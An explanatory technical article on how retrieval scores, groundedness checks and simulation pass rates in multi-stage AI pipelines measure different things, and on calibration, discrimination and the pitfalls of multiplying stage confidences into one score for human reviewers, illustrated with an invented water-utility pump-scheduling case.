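# Combining Confidence Signals from Multi-Stage AI Pipelines into One Score for Human Reviewers

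## The pipeline, the score and the reviewer

Many AI systems are pipelines, meaning they work in a series of stages. Each stage takes an input, produces an output and can fail on its own. For example, a search may return documents, a language model may draft an answer from them, a checker may compare the answer with the documents, and a simulator may try the answer out. Stages often also produce numbers, such as a similarity score from the search or the share of claims that passed the checker. People use these stage signals to judge how much to trust the output. Some designers compute one combined score from several stage signals. A human reviewer sees this score next to the result, then accepts or rejects the result.

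*Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) describes PROBE, a pipeline of this kind from Cisco that diagnoses Wi-Fi faults from recordings of network traffic. One language model proposes diagnoses in several separate runs, a second gives an independent opinion, and a third reconciles the proposals with the recording. The combined score is a weighted sum of the validity of the cited evidence (30%), agreement between the runs (45%) and agreement between the first two models (25%). If the score falls below 0.70, the diagnosis goes to a person.

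Journal editors are the reviewers in a workspace that Guérard, Almasi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Interactive Evidence-RAG Peer-Review Workspace for the Journal of Digital History*, built. Software retrieves passages from a submitted paper, and a language model judges whether those passages support a peer reviewer's comment. The editor gets a confidence score together with its components:

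$$\text{Confidence} = 0.15R + 0.25M + 0.45E + 0.15S$$

Here R is the strength of the retrieval match, M is the model's rating of the strength of support, E is how specifically the passages address the comment, and S is how much of the paper they cover. Each lies between 0 and 1. Guérard and colleagues call the score heuristic and have not yet tested the weights.

### A water network

In an invented example, a town's water utility runs pumps that lift water into a hilltop tank, and an AI assistant proposes changes to the pump schedule. The assistant retrieves pump manuals and past incident reports, drafts a new schedule, checks the draft against the documents, and runs it through a hydraulic simulation, which models the flows and pressures in the pipes. An engineer then approves or rejects the change.

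Tonight's proposal comes with three stage signals: 0.9 for retrieval, 0.9 for groundedness and 0.8 for simulation. Drafting has no signal of its own. Groundedness is the extent to which the supplied documents support the claims in the draft. A grounded claim can still be false, for example if the manual is out of date. Suppose for now that everyone at the utility reads the three numbers as probabilities, so that 0.9 for retrieval means a 90% chance that it found the right documents.

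The proposal's final outcome is whether it was right, which somebody has to establish later. In *WaterAdmin*, for example, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulate a water network where a good schedule keeps pressure near 60 pounds per square inch, and always between 20 and 100, while using little electricity. They also warn that a language model choosing pump settings directly may propose physically impossible ones, and in their system a separate optimizer sets the pumps. The simulation stage in the invented case is there to catch such proposals.

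The stages are realistic. Goldshtein, Perelman and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making*, built a pipeline that retrieves software documentation, uses it to write code and runs the code on EPANET, the standard simulator for water networks. The closest counterpart to the whole assistant is an agent that Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues (2026) designed for Amman in *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation*. The agent would retrieve operating policies, compare sensor readings with a simulation and adjust pump speeds. Actions below a confidence threshold would not run automatically, and operators would have to approve critical actions. So far they have built the simulation, anomaly detection and written reports. They have not yet built policy retrieval or pump control, and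 they give no formula for the confidence used in the threshold.

### Two jobs for one number

A combined score can do two different jobs. The first is to decide which cases a person sees. The system acts on answers that score above an escalation threshold and sends the others to a reviewer, which Alves and Vermeersch (2026) call gating in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. The water utility could let any proposal above 0.95 take effect overnight and keep the rest for the engineer in the morning. A fuller treatment would also account for how often the engineer is wrong. Research on "learning to defer" usually models the human expert's performance explicitly, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes.

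The other job is to inform the person who is already looking. Guérard and colleagues want their score to help editors decide where to focus, and the editor makes every decision. PROBE's score does some of both, because the system escalates low-scoring cases and also records for the reviewer which component lowered the score. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the two jobs separately, using puzzles. Some participants saw the AI's probabilities beside its answer. The researchers also calculated what would have happened under a rule that accepted the AI's answer outright whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart.

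The distinction matters because the two jobs demand different properties of the number.

### Calibration, discrimination and two measures of error

A score is calibrated if, among cases with score p, a fraction p turn out right. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the simplest illustration: of ten predictions made with confidence 0.7, seven should be correct, and if only four are, the model is miscalibrated at that level. In symbols, with S for the score and Y equal to 1 when the result is right and 0 when it is wrong,

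$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = p) = p \quad \text{for every score } p \text{ in use.}$$

This is a property of groups of cases. No single outcome, tonight's included, can confirm or refute a score of 0.7.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right results above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right result has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

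Ten past proposals from the invented utility show how AUROC is calculated. Five scored 0.9, and four of those were right. The other five scored 0.6, and two of those were right. The six right proposals and four wrong ones form 24 right-wrong pairs. The right proposal has the higher score in 12 pairs, the scores tie in 10, and the wrong proposal has the higher score in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

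Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score is from being calibrated. The recipe is to sort cases into bins of similar score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction that were right, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{fraction right}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

The utility's upper bin has a gap of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the lower bin a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each bin holds half the cases, so ECE is 0.15. ECE has a known weakness, which is that the result depends on the bins. Pavlovic's example puts nine predictions into five bins and gives an ECE of about 0.104, but with ten bins, half are empty. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that ECE tends to shrink as the number of cases grows, even when the model's calibration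 stays the same. Comparing ECE values from test sets of different sizes is therefore risky.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (S_i - Y_i)^2$$

A proposal with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 if it turns out right and 0.81 if it turns out wrong. The average over the utility's ten cases is 0.225, and lower is better. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) show how to split this average into the squared calibration error, here 0.025, and refinement, here 0.20. Refinement is the variance of the outcomes among cases that share a score, so it is low when cases with the same score mostly turn out the same way.

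Suppose the utility now recalibrates the score, using the known outcomes to replace 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4. Or suppose it stops sorting cases and shows 0.6 for every proposal, which is the base rate (the overall fraction that were right).

| Score on the ten proposals | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Recalibrated: 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
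| Constant: 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Recalibration removes the calibration error without changing the ranking, though the zero error is optimistic because the remapping is tested on the same ten cases used to fit it. The constant score is just as well calibrated but useless for both jobs. As a gate, it lets through either everything or nothing, and the engineer can't use it to distinguish tonight's proposal from any other night's.

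Foster and Hart make the same point with weather. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of a population in which half the cases have a 0.9 chance of success and half have a 0.1 chance. A score of 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated, but an engineer could not use it to tell which schedules are likely to succeed.

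Real scores come close to this. Alves and Vermeersch tested eight ways of scoring answers from one small language model. Nearly all the answers were to reading-comprehension questions, and 81% were correct. The model's stated confidence had a respectable ECE of 0.07 but an AUROC of only 0.57. A small classifier that read the model's internal state had a much worse ECE, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.88. Both had Brier scores of about 0.16, roughly the same as a constant set at the base rate, which is a good reason never to report the Brier score alone. Recalibration cut the classifier's ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09. The stated confidence still had a Brier score of 0.15 after recalibration, because it was poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

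Gating depends on how well a score ranks answers. Alves and Vermeersch asked how many answers each score could release without review if 95% of the released answers had to be correct. The classifier released 62.1% at a threshold of 0.53, before any recalibration, while the self-reported confidence released none. Of the answers the classifier left for human review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% overall. The low threshold isn't a problem for a gate, because the designer can set it from known outcomes and nobody has to read the number. But a reviewer who saw "0.53" would read it as roughly even odds and would badly underrate many of the answers.

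The threshold has to come from outcomes on similar material, though. On six other question sets, the same classifier could release only 20.7% at the 95% target, even with a freshly chosen threshold. PROBE shows what can happen when the threshold and the scores do not match. Across the 103 cases that Henry and colleagues scored, the combined score never exceeded 0.625, so the rule of escalating below 0.70 would have sent every case to a person, although by their own measure the full pipeline was right in 96 cases out of 100. The score also separated right from wrong diagnoses poorly. Its AUROC was 0.41 for the full pipeline, but that figure means little because it rests on only four errors. The diagnoses before reconciliation gave a fairer test because a quarter of them were wrong, and there the AUROC was 0.55.

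### The argument for a single score

The case for showing a reviewer one combined score has four premises.

1. Each stage signal is a probability that the stage succeeded.
2. Combining the signals yields the probability that the whole result is right.
3. That probability is all a reviewer needs.
4. Reviewers use it well.

If all four conditions hold, the engineer loses nothing by seeing one number instead of three. The first two are about the number and matter for both jobs. The last two are about the person who reads it, so they aren't needed when the score is used only for gating.

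The way designers define the signals gives reason to doubt the first premise. Part of PROBE's evidence signal is the fraction of cited data frames that exist in the recording. Like a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, but a diagnosis can cite only genuine frames and still be wrong. In the editors' workspace, the component M rises with the model's support for a comment, so a "not supported" verdict tends to get low confidence even when it is correct. Confidence averaged 0.46 for "not supported" verdicts and 0.84 for "supported" ones.

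Tonight's proposal gives reason to doubt the second premise. Multiplying 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 gives about 0.65, averaging them gives about 0.87, and taking the lowest gives 0.8. At most one of these can be the probability that the schedule is right, and the three signals alone are not enough to determine which. Assuming that every signal is perfectly calibrated does not help. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrated confidences for single steps can multiply to a miscalibrated figure for the whole run, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that averages and other combinations do not in general preserve calibration either. A utility with enough recorded outcomes might still fit a calibrated combined score directly, so the second premise could hold in practice even where the first is false.

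The third premise is the easiest to take for granted. Lin and colleagues reject it, arguing that different kinds of doubt need different responses, such as asking the user about an ambiguous request or searching again for a missing fact. A weak retrieval signal would be a reason for the engineer to open the manual, and a weak simulation signal would be a reason to rerun the model with a higher evening demand. With only a score of 0.65, the engineer can't tell which to do.

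The fourth is a claim about behaviour, so no amount of calibration can establish it. Cohen and colleagues found that the most helpful form of AI support depended on the task, and displayed probabilities were among the forms they studied.

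## What retrieval scores, groundedness checks and simulation outputs each measure

The first premise is that each stage signal is the probability that its stage succeeded. The utility's three signals look alike but could have been computed in different ways. Suppose the retrieval signal of 0.9 is the similarity between the assistant's query and the best-matching document, the groundedness signal of 0.9 is the share of the draft's claims that passed the checker (nine of ten), and the simulation signal of 0.8 is the share of simulated nights that stayed within the pressure limits (80 of 100). Then only the simulation signal estimates a probability, and that probability is for the simulated network, not the real one.

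### Retrieval scores

Most search stages compare texts through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, and training gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. Veselý (2026), in *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, defines the usual measure of closeness, the cosine similarity between a query q and a document c:

$$\cos(q, c) = \frac{\langle \phi(q), \phi(c) \rangle}{\lVert \phi(q) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(c) \rVert}$$

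φ(q) and φ(c) are the two embeddings. The formula multiplies their matching entries, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the embeddings' lengths, giving a value between −1 and 1. It doesn't measure whether the document answers the query. The same value can also mean different things in different collections. Veselý points out that a best score of 0.85 is more impressive where most documents score 0.4 than where most score 0.75.

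A reranker is a second model that reads the query and one passage together and scores the pair. This is usually more accurate than comparing separate embeddings, but slower, so designers run it only on the best results of a first search. The raw score can be any number, and software often rescales it to between 0 and 1. The rescaled score may be a reasonable estimate of a probability, but only the probability of the label used in the reranker's training data. If annotators marked web passages as relevant or irrelevant to a search, a score of 0.9 means at best a 90% chance that an annotator would mark the passage relevant.

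Rank fusion merges the results of several searches, such as an embedding search and a keyword search. A common formula scores each passage by adding up 1/(60 + r) over the searches, where r is the passage's rank in each one. With two searches, the highest possible score is 2/61, or about 0.033. A passage ranked first in both searches gets that score even if it matches the query poorly.

All of these scores measure closeness to the query, but the assistant needs documents that are sufficient for a complete answer. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved passages. It defines relevance as a match of topic and usefulness as the change in answer quality when the model receives the passages.

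*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes how relevant passages can lack enough evidence for an answer. Suppose the assistant needs to know how often the hilltop pump may start and how long it must rest between starts. The documents might give the limit on starts but not the resting time. They might discuss pump starts in detail without giving any limits. Or the manual might list the limits by motor type while only an incident report names the installed motor, so neither document is enough alone. The search always returns its best matches, however poor they are, so it doesn't flag these gaps.

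The drafting model also can't be relied on to detect when the documents lack the answer. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 language models to reply "unanswerable" in that case, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence.

#### Predicting whether the documents suffice

Veselý tried to turn retrieval scores into a probability that a search succeeded. His method, GeneralQPP, computes 24 features without reading the documents. Most describe the shape of the list of similarity scores, such as the gap between the first and tenth results, and others describe the query, such as its length. A small classifier learns from past searches which patterns go with success. The best page scored 0.343 above the tenth in one successful search, and only 0.013 above it for a question outside the collection. But the gap was only 0.019 in another successful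 search, where several pages scored almost equally well, so the method needs other features too.

Veselý tested it on two collections of page images. One was a benchmark with 14,514 queries in eight fields, including physics and finance. The other was a set of Czech nuclear regulations with 1,510 synthetic queries, 500 of which asked about things the regulations do not cover. A search counted as successful if the top ten results included a page that was enough to answer the query. For comparison, a multimodal language model running locally read the retrieved pages and judged whether they were enough. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

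| Signal | Success, eight fields | Success, Czech regulations | Answerable or out of scope, Czech regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best similarity score | 0.593 | 0.545 | 0.489 |
| GeneralQPP | 0.856 | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| Language model as judge | 0.649 | 0.876 | 0.886 |
| GeneralQPP and judge together | 0.863 | 0.931 | 0.970 |

The best similarity score in the first row was no better than chance at identifying which questions could be answered from the regulations. This is a problem for the utility, because its retrieval signal is the same kind of score.

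GeneralQPP's AUROC lead over the judge, 0.856 to 0.649, shrinks on fields it wasn't trained on. The 0.856 is the average for eight classifiers, each trained on queries from the field where Veselý tested it. A single classifier for all eight fields had an AUROC of 0.771, which fell to 0.706 on fields left out of training. The judge had no such training. It did much better on the Czech regulations, but struggled there with pages that looked plausible. With thresholds set to accept 90% of ordinary questions, the judge let through 28% of out-of-scope questions and GeneralQPP let through 12%.

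Some judges are too strict. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a system that checks whether it has enough evidence before it stops searching. Its judge called 31.6% of sufficient evidence insufficient and had a false-positive rate of 6.44%.

Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a scorer that reads the passages themselves. It checks whether they cover every part of the question, whether any passage seems to offer an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state suggests that the passages together are sufficient. The test measured how often each method ranked a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one, where chance is 0.5. RINSE scored 0.837 on average, a frontier model asked directly scored 0.784, and a small model given the same prompt scored 0.540. Used as a gate in front of the 12 language models, RINSE cut the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%,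 but it also cut the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%.

Fitting a retrieval signal to outcomes can turn it into a probability. GeneralQPP's single classifier for all eight fields had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.031 on held-out queries from those fields. But the probability covers only retrieval success as Veselý defines it, which he calls a "lossy proxy" for a correct answer because the model may mishandle a good page or piece together an answer from several partial ones.

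Relevant passages found by the search may not reach the model. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in 27% of the questions for which the search had found every needed paragraph, the answer was left out when the software packed the passages into a limited prompt. Across all the questions, the model's answers had an average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 0.596 when the prompt contained the correct answer and 0.123 when it did not.

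### Groundedness checks

One way to check groundedness is with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. A typical check has five steps.

1. Split the draft into separate claims.
2. Pair each claim with each retrieved passage.
3. For each pair, compute the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Keep the highest probability of support for each claim.
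5. Combine the claims, for example by taking the share whose probability of support exceeds 0.5.

The numbers in step 3 are probabilities, at least in form, but the share in step 5 is only the fraction of claims that passed the check. In the invented example, nine of ten claims passed. Taken at face value, this means that the documents do not support the whole draft, not that there is a 90% chance that they do. The share also counts every claim equally, whether it is a remark about the weather or the hour at which the pump starts. And because the check looks at one passage at a time, it can reject a claim that needs two passages together, such as the limit for the motor that is actually installed.

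The other common method is to have a language model judge the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes the full prompt for such a judge. The judge receives an article, a question and an answer, and decides whether the article alone supports every part of the answer. It may accept direct inferences and remarks that make no specific factual claim. It reasons step by step before giving one of two verdicts. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, a commercial tool, works similarly and returns "yes" or "no" with an explanation. A strict judge of this kind should return "no" for tonight's draft, even though the entailment check gave it 0.9.

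Designers can get a number from a judge by asking for a score, or by repeating the question and counting the verdicts. Counting measures how consistent the judge is, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Scores can be poorly calibrated. The judge in Veselý's study rated the sufficiency of pages from 0 to 100, and its raw ratings had an ECE of 0.249 on the eight-field benchmark, which recalibration cut to 0.041.

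Reports of judges' accuracy vary widely. In *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), an internal review found that a GPT-5.2 judge was right 99% of the time, which the researchers attribute to a clear rubric and simple yes-or-no decisions. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compares a GPT-5.4 judge with human raters on an assistant's answers to questions about student policies. On groundedness, which both scored from 0 to 2, the averages were almost identical, at 1.667 for the judge and 1.632 for the humans. But agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.400. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

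The apparent contradiction between these results may come partly from kappa, which can be low when most answers get the same mark, even if the judge is usually right. For example, if 95% of answers are grounded, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but has a kappa of 0. However, the engineer is looking at one draft, and a judge that gets the average right can still be wrong about that draft.

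#### Grounded but wrong

Even a perfect groundedness check would pass a draft that accurately copies an out-of-date manual, so the schedule in that draft could be wrong for the pump now installed.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a way to produce such cases by planting contradictions in retrieved passages and having a model write answers from the altered text. An answer that repeats the planted error is faithful to the altered text but contradicts the original passage. A judge that sees only the altered passage has no basis for rejecting the answer.

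Human raters in *Unjamming Deferrals* gave the same answers an average of 1.632 out of 2 for groundedness but 1.240 for correctness. The language-model judge was of little help with correctness. It gave an average of 1.442 and agreed only slightly with the human raters (kappa = 0.144). Answers can also be correct but ungrounded. *Legal RAG Bench* scores retrieval, groundedness and correctness separately, partly to catch answers that are correct even though the model invented facts that were not in its documents.

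A groundedness check is also a poor substitute for a sufficiency check. One method that Chen and colleagues tested has a model write an answer, then measures how well the passages support it. On news stories about invented events, this method ranked full evidence above evidence that lacked a needed passage only 51.7% of the time. The method used a small model, and it reached 92.9% on questions about recent Wikipedia articles. The invented news is a harder test because the model could not have memorized the events and had to rely on the passages.

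### What a simulation tests

*An enhanced simulation-based iterated local search metaheuristic* (2020) describes how EPANET, the simulator from the earlier water examples, runs a simulation. EPANET solves hydraulic equations to find the flows and pressures at successive points in time. The software then compares the results with limits, such as a minimum pressure at every junction and a maximum water speed in every pipe, so each run gives a single pass or fail.

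The invented utility repeats this 100 times with different water demands, drawn at random from a range that its staff consider realistic. This is a Monte Carlo method. The signal of 0.8 estimates the probability that the simulated network stays within its limits, given those demands. The uncertainty from using only 100 runs is easy to calculate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

With 10,000 runs it would be 0.004. But more runs only bring the signal closer to the simulator's answer, and if the simulator models the pipes incorrectly, all the runs share that error.

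Several recent systems use simulations to test proposals. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), a language model generates strategies for a production line, a digital twin (a simulation that receives ongoing data from the real system) tests them, and a person reviews the evidence at the end. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), language-model agents try different settings in a digital twin over several runs to find the most effective ones. Choosing the best simulated result favours settings whose performance the simulator overestimates.

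*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for data centres, except that reinforcement learning proposes the actions instead of a language model. Experts review the simulated outcomes and can approve an action, change it or fall back on a conservative one.

#### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether a simulator does what its specification requires, for example whether it solves its equations correctly. Validation means measuring how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. NASA (2026) defines both terms in a draft handbook on modelling and simulation, which has a separate term, "results robustness", for results that stay stable when the inputs vary slightly. Staff can learn something about robustness from the utility's repeated runs, but the runs do not validate the simulator because nobody compares them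 with the real network.

When a language model writes the simulation code, the output can also be wrong because the code doesn't do what the user asked. Goldshtein and colleagues want people without programming skills to be able to turn a request into a finished simulation with no manual review of the code. Syntax and runtime checks can catch code that crashes, but they can't catch errors such as closing the wrong valve if the code still runs.

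Validation covers only the conditions under which the simulation was compared with the real system. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls these conditions the domain of validation and notes that people can still use a simulation outside it, where the program will usually run and print a result as normal. The draft handbook also defines "limits of operation", beyond which the accuracy and uncertainty of results are "indeterminate". A pass beyond those limits shows that the simulated network met the limits it was checked against, but not how closely the real network would match the simulation.

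Low pressure is a good example, since it is one of the main things the engineer wants to rule out. *A Dynamic Simulation-Optimization Model for Adaptive Management* (2014) uses EPANET in a mode that assumes customers always receive all the water they demand. Real taps deliver less when pressure is too low, so the results become questionable. The paper recommends a different solver for such conditions, in which the water delivered depends on the pressure.

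#### Model discrepancy

The gap between a simulator and reality has a name, model discrepancy. *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) describes it as a mismatch that remains even at the best input setting. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, write a measurement of the real system as a sum, which in simplified notation is

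$$y^F(x) = y^S(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here x stands for conditions such as demand and pump speed, and θ for properties that staff cannot measure directly, such as the roughness of old pipes. y^S is the simulator's output, δ is the discrepancy and ε is measurement noise. Repeated runs vary x, and sometimes θ, but the simulator's output does not include δ.

Staff usually adjust θ until the simulator agrees with the gauges. Engineers also call this calibration, but it is unrelated to calibrated probabilities, so "tuning" is clearer here. Tuning can hide a discrepancy. Li and Xiong explain that, without further assumptions, every value of θ has some discrepancy function that makes it fit the real system exactly. Staff therefore cannot tell from the measurements alone whether θ is wrong or the simulator is flawed.

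An error in the utility's map could affect tonight's proposal. Suppose the map places one district about 7 feet too high, so the simulator predicts a pressure there that is 3 pounds per square inch (psi) too low. Staff make the simulated pipes smoother than the real ones, which removes 3 psi of friction loss, and the simulator then matches the gauges on ordinary evenings. But friction loss grows roughly with the square of the flow, so it about doubles on a hot evening with 40% more flow. The tuned simulator then leaves out about 6 psi of friction. The map error still offsets only 3 psi, so the predicted pressure is about 3 psi too high.

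Suppose tonight is such an evening. In the 100 runs, the district's lowest pressure follows a bell curve with an average of 24.2 psi and a standard deviation of 5 psi. The minimum allowed is 20 psi, so about 80% of the runs pass, and a million runs would give the same result. But the real average would be 21.2 psi, which makes the real chance of staying above the minimum only about 59%.

Predictions outside the tested range can sometimes be accurate. Li and Xiong used their method to accurately predict how mirrors used in chipmaking respond to temperatures far above those in the data. But the method needs an assumption about the average discrepancy over parts of the tested range. Without better information the default is zero, which would be wrong in the example. Live data can help, and Fasha and colleagues note that sensor readings allow continuous tuning and validation of a hydraulic model,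 but there are no readings from a hot evening until one has happened.

*WaterAdmin*, a pump-control system, shows how heavily results can depend on a simulator. Wen and colleagues trained and tested its optimizer in EPANET, so any error in the simulated network affects both steps. They did not test the controller on a real network. Even in simulation, the best version broke the lower pressure limit at a rate of about 15%. They prefer a detailed simulator because, they write, simplified hydraulic models often deviate significantly from real water systems.

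### The model's own stated confidence

The utility's drafting step produces no confidence signal, but a designer could ask the language model how confident it is. The answer may be a percentage, and it applies to whatever the designer asked about, such as the current step or the whole run.

A model's stated confidence is easy to get but often uninformative. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also argue that a model cannot estimate the uncertainty that comes from tools and the outside world by introspection. For example, an assistant that relies on the utility's map of its pipes cannot tell by introspection that the map is wrong.

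Chen and colleagues tested a related measure, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being true. On the invented news, it ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence only 52.0% of the time. The model still assigned high probabilities to answers that the passages did not support.

### Why a common scale is not enough

The signals measure different things on different scales.

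| Signal | Event or quantity | Scale | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Closeness in meaning of query and document | −1 to 1, not a probability | Relevant documents that lack the answer |
| Reranker score | Relevance, as labelled in the training data | Any number, often squeezed into 0 to 1 | Gaps in the passages taken together |
| Rank-fusion score | Position in several result lists | At most about 0.033 for two lists | Searches in which every match is poor |
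| Sufficiency predictor | Whether the search found enough to answer | A ranking score, or a probability after fitting | Unfamiliar subjects, and wrong documents |
| Share of supported claims | How much of the draft the documents support | 0 to 1, not a probability | False documents, and which claim failed |
| Judge's verdict | Whether the documents support the whole draft | Yes or no, sometimes a score | False documents, and the judge's own errors |
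| Simulation pass rate | Whether the simulated network stays within limits | A probability, given the simulator and its inputs | Model discrepancy |
| Stated confidence | Whatever the model was asked about | Usually 0 to 100% | Errors in tools and the outside world |

A tempting fix is to rescale each signal so that its lowest past value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Suppose the utility's retrieval signal has ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Tonight's 0.9 becomes

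$$\frac{0.90 - 0.70}{0.95 - 0.70} = 0.8$$

which now equals the simulation signal. But the match is an accident of the utility's records. If one odd query last month had scored 0.45, tonight's value would be (0.90 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.9, although nothing about tonight's documents would be different. Equal values need not mean equal reliability either. In past cases with a rescaled retrieval signal near 0.8, the documents might have sufficed half the time, while a simulation signal near 0.8 might have gone with acceptable pressure seven times in ten.

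Chen and colleagues had to combine three component scores in RINSE that had different scales and tended to rise with the number of passages. They subtracted the effect of that number, centred each score on its average and divided by its standard deviation. The scores were then easy to add up, but they were still not equally informative. On the invented news, the component that looks for possible answers performed near chance. Including it helped lower the combined result to 0.773, compared with 0.799 when the component that checks coverage was used alone.

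*From OCR to Analysis* (Guo and Wei, 2026) describes a pipeline that corrects errors in scanned historical texts. The corrections come from rules, models and people, each with its own kind of confidence score. Guo and Wei do not assume that these scores are calibrated or comparable across tools, and use them only to rank corrections within one fixed pipeline.

Recalibration goes further than rescaling because it ties each value to known outcomes. For each case, the utility would have to record whether the documents were sufficient, whether they supported the draft and whether the real pressure stayed within limits. With enough records, each signal could become a calibrated probability, and the first premise would hold. The probabilities would still refer to three different events, and a schedule can be wrong even when all three occur. It might keep the pressure within limits but waste electricity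 by running two pumps where one would do.

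## Multiplying stage confidences

Suppose the utility has recalibrated its signals so that each one is now a probability. It has records of 1,000 past proposals with the same three signals as tonight's. The documents were sufficient for 900 of them, the documents supported the draft in 900, and the real pressure stayed within limits in 800. The utility counts a schedule as right if all three were true, and as wrong otherwise. These counts are compatible with any probability from 0.6 to 0.8 that tonight's schedule is right. Multiplying 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 may seem natural, but it gives only one value in that range, 0.648.

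### The chain rule

Let D be the event that the documents are sufficient, G the event that they support the draft, and W the event that the pressure stays within limits. The chance of all three is exactly

$$P(D, G, W) = P(D) \times P(G \mid D) \times P(W \mid D, G)$$

The bar means "given", so P(G | D) is the chance that the documents support the draft when they are sufficient. By definition, this equals P(D, G) / P(D). Multiplying it by P(D) therefore gives P(D, G), and multiplying that by P(W | D, G) gives the chance of all three. In longer pipelines, each factor is likewise the chance that a stage succeeds given that every earlier stage did.

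The simple product instead uses P(G) and P(W), the success rates over all proposals. This is correct if the stages are independent, meaning that success at some stages doesn't change the probability of success at the others.

Suppose they are not independent. When the documents have gaps, the drafting model fills them from memory, so unsupported drafts are more common. Of the 900 proposals with sufficient documents, 855 (95%) had a supported draft, and 727 of those 855 (85%) kept the pressure within limits. The chain rule gives

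$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.85 \approx 0.727$$

The overall rates are still 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The other 45 supported drafts came from proposals with insufficient documents, and the other 73 nights of acceptable pressure came from proposals that failed at retrieval or groundedness. So all three signals are calibrated, but their product is about 8 percentage points too low.

Testing each stage separately does not solve the problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that an error bound averaged over standalone inputs need not hold for the inputs that earlier stages produce. A groundedness checker that does well on tidy test documents may do worse on whatever the search returns. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of a human reviewer whose past success at catching errors may not carry over to a stronger drafting model,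 because that model's errors may be more fluent and easier to trust.

### The range of possible values

The limits of 0.6 and 0.8 come from counting failures. Of the 1,000 proposals, 100 failed at retrieval, 100 at groundedness and 200 at simulation. If no proposal failed at more than one stage, 400 had a failure and 600 were right. If every proposal that failed at retrieval or groundedness also failed at simulation, only 200 had a failure and 800 were right.

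For stages with success rates $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the general rule is

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a short proof of both limits. The chance that at least one stage fails cannot exceed the sum of the stages' separate chances of failure, so the chance that the whole run succeeds is at least one minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. The run also cannot succeed more often than its weakest stage, which gives the upper limit.

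The product is near the bottom of this range when failures are rare. For three stages that each succeed 99% of the time, the range is 0.97 to 0.99 and the product is 0.970, so the error hardly matters. For ten stages at 95%, the range is 0.50 to 0.95 and the product is 0.60.

Tonight's range is narrower but still wide enough to change a decision. With an escalation threshold of 0.7, the proposal would go to the engineer if scored by the product (0.648) but would pass if scored by the chain rule (0.727).

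### Correlation between stages

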